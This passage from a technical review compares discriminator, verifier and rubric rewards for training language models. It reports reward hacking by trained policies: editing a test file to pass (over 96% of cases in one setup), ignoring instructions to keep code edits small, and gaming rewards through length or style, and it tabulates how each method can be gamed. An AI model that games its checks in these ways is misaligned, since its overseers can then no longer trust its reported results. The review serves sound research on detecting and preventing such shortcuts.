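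A stronger penalty does not correct the discriminator's errors. With β = 1, a response whose logit is too high by 5 becomes about 148 times too probable relative to the others. Beltran-Velez and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the discriminator only the output of a frozen, pretrained image network, which hides many irrelevant artifacts. In theory, the model then makes the smallest change needed to match the real images in this representation.

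Their results are strong: on one image model, SiT, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, fell from 9.38 to 2.62 (lower is better). However, the experiments didn't include text. GRPO would also upset the balance between reward and penalty, because it rescales each group's rewards by a different amount. Using a fixed reward for text would require leaving rewards unstandardized and a representation that hides style without hiding errors, which nobody has yet demonstrated. Until then, refitting is the better-supported choice for language models.

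### Adding a discriminator to a verifier

Where a program can check the result, the discriminator can judge only how the policy reached it. Damani and colleagues call their version of this VARL. Its reward is

R = V · D,

where V is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 otherwise. A response that looks like the expert's but fails earns nothing. The discriminator therefore needs to train only on policy responses that pass.

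VARL's clearest benefit was in bug fixing. Training on unit tests alone taught the policy to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone, but kept changes about as small as those people make. Training on the discriminator's reward alone also kept changes small but didn't improve accuracy, because in this case the discriminator had learned to recognize what human fixes look like but not whether they work.

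For stories, VARL used an AI judge's preference in place of the check, and the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preference alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

The third task, Countdown-Code, had a deliberate flaw that let the policy pass by editing the test file. With ordinary verifier training, the policy ended up cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. With VARL, it cheated in about 1% of cases and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. This result isn't guaranteed, because an ideal discriminator would favour cheating while it was less common in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations.

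Adding V and D instead of multiplying them worked about as well for bug fixing but not on Countdown-Code. If a cheat has a V of 1 and the discriminator gives it a D of 0.02, its reward is still 1.02 with addition, compared with 0.02 with multiplication.

GRPO can undo part of this protection. Suppose one response in a group of eight cheats and earns 0.02, while the other seven fail without cheating and earn zero. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, the cheating response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. Setting very small products to zero, or skipping groups in which no response earns a meaningful reward, would prevent this.

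### Testing for shortcuts

Length is the easiest shortcut to check because measuring it doesn't require a judge. The policy's average response length should stay close to the expert's on the same prompts, as should its counts of headings, list items and stock phrases. The AUC between expert and policy responses is also worth tracking. A fall towards 0.5 may be progress, but a fall well below 0.5 means that the policy's responses regularly outscore the expert's, as in PARED's frozen run.

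Editing responses and rescoring them can show what the discriminator relies on. Some edits should change the style but keep the content, for example by turning a list into a paragraph or padding the text. Others should damage the content but keep the style, as R-AIRL's corruptions do. If padding raises the score more than introducing a wrong number lowers it, the reward isn't ready for training.

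Reranking a fixed set of responses is a further test that takes little compute, but a reward that passes it can still train a poor policy. Reranking with R-AIRL's reward improved on random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the 7-billion-parameter model that had reached only 38.4% on GSM8K when trained with a reward for every token.

During training, the reward should rise together with an independent measure of quality. In several R-AIRL runs, the reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell while the share of correct answers didn't improve. Where no objective test exists, the final judge should be a different model from any that supplied features or rewards. Comparing responses of similar length also helps rule out a bias towards long ones.

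### Replacing the discriminator with a rubric

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, argue against learned discriminators altogether. They point out that a single score indicates how good a response is but not what it lacks. In their alternative, ROPD, the expert model writes a rubric for each prompt. It compares four of its own responses with eight from the policy and lists 4 to 12 weighted criteria, such as "correctly factorizes the expression". It then checks each policy response against each criterion, without seeing its own responses or being told which model wrote the response. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

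In one example, a rubric gave a partly correct proof 17 of 22 points and a made-up proof only 5, while a judge that gave a single score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. GRPO rescales the scores, which makes the rubric's wider gap less important. The policy also receives only the total score, not the results for individual criteria. A rubric can therefore help only by ordering or spacing the responses better.

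Hong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GPT-5.2 as the expert. The table shows accuracy on problems from two years of AIME, a US mathematics competition.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| GAD | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| AI judge without a rubric | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| ROPD | 65.0% | 58.8% |

The judge without a rubric scored within about 2.5 points of ROPD, so most of ROPD's advantage over GAD came from having a capable model assess each response, and the rubric added little. On three benchmarks outside competition mathematics, all the methods scored within 1.4 points of one another.

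This is still strong evidence against using GAD to teach mathematics, and it agrees with the bug-fixing result. It doesn't count against every learned discriminator, because RARO's critic improved mathematical accuracy. Hong and colleagues didn't include RARO in their comparison.

They also found that the rubric reward separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.90. The probability an expert model assigned to the same text had an AUC of only 0.35, worse than chance. This comparison is with distillation from an expert's token probabilities, not from a discriminator.

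### What each method needs and how a policy can game it

ROPD requires much more from the expert than GAD does. GAD needs one stored response per prompt, while ROPD needs several, and in these experiments the expert also had to write and apply rubrics throughout training. The rubric work isn't possible if the demonstrations come from an archive or from people who are no longer available.

| Method | What the expert or user must supply | How the policy can game the reward |
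|---|---|---|
| GAD | One response per prompt | Longer text or other features of style |
| R-AIRL | Worked solutions with comparable final answers | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| RARO | One answer per prompt | Answers that mislead the critic |
| PARED | Demonstrations, chosen features and a model to score them | Pushing one feature too far, or misleading the scoring model |
| VARL | Demonstrations and a verifier | Cheats that pass the check and resemble the demonstrations |
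| ROPD | Several responses per prompt, plus rubrics and grading during training | Meeting the wording of a criterion without its purpose |

If a program can check the answers, it should supply the main reward, with a discriminator added only if how the model responds also matters. If no program can check the answers but a capable model can grade responses during training, a plain AI judge is the natural baseline. A rubric or a discriminator is worth the extra work only if it outperforms that judge.

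The case for using a discriminator is strongest when only stored demonstrations are available. In that setting, RARO is the better-supported choice for problems that need reasoning. GAD suits general chat, where the policy should also learn the expert's style, and PARED suits cases where a few known features cover most of what matters. For all three, the baseline to improve on is fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.
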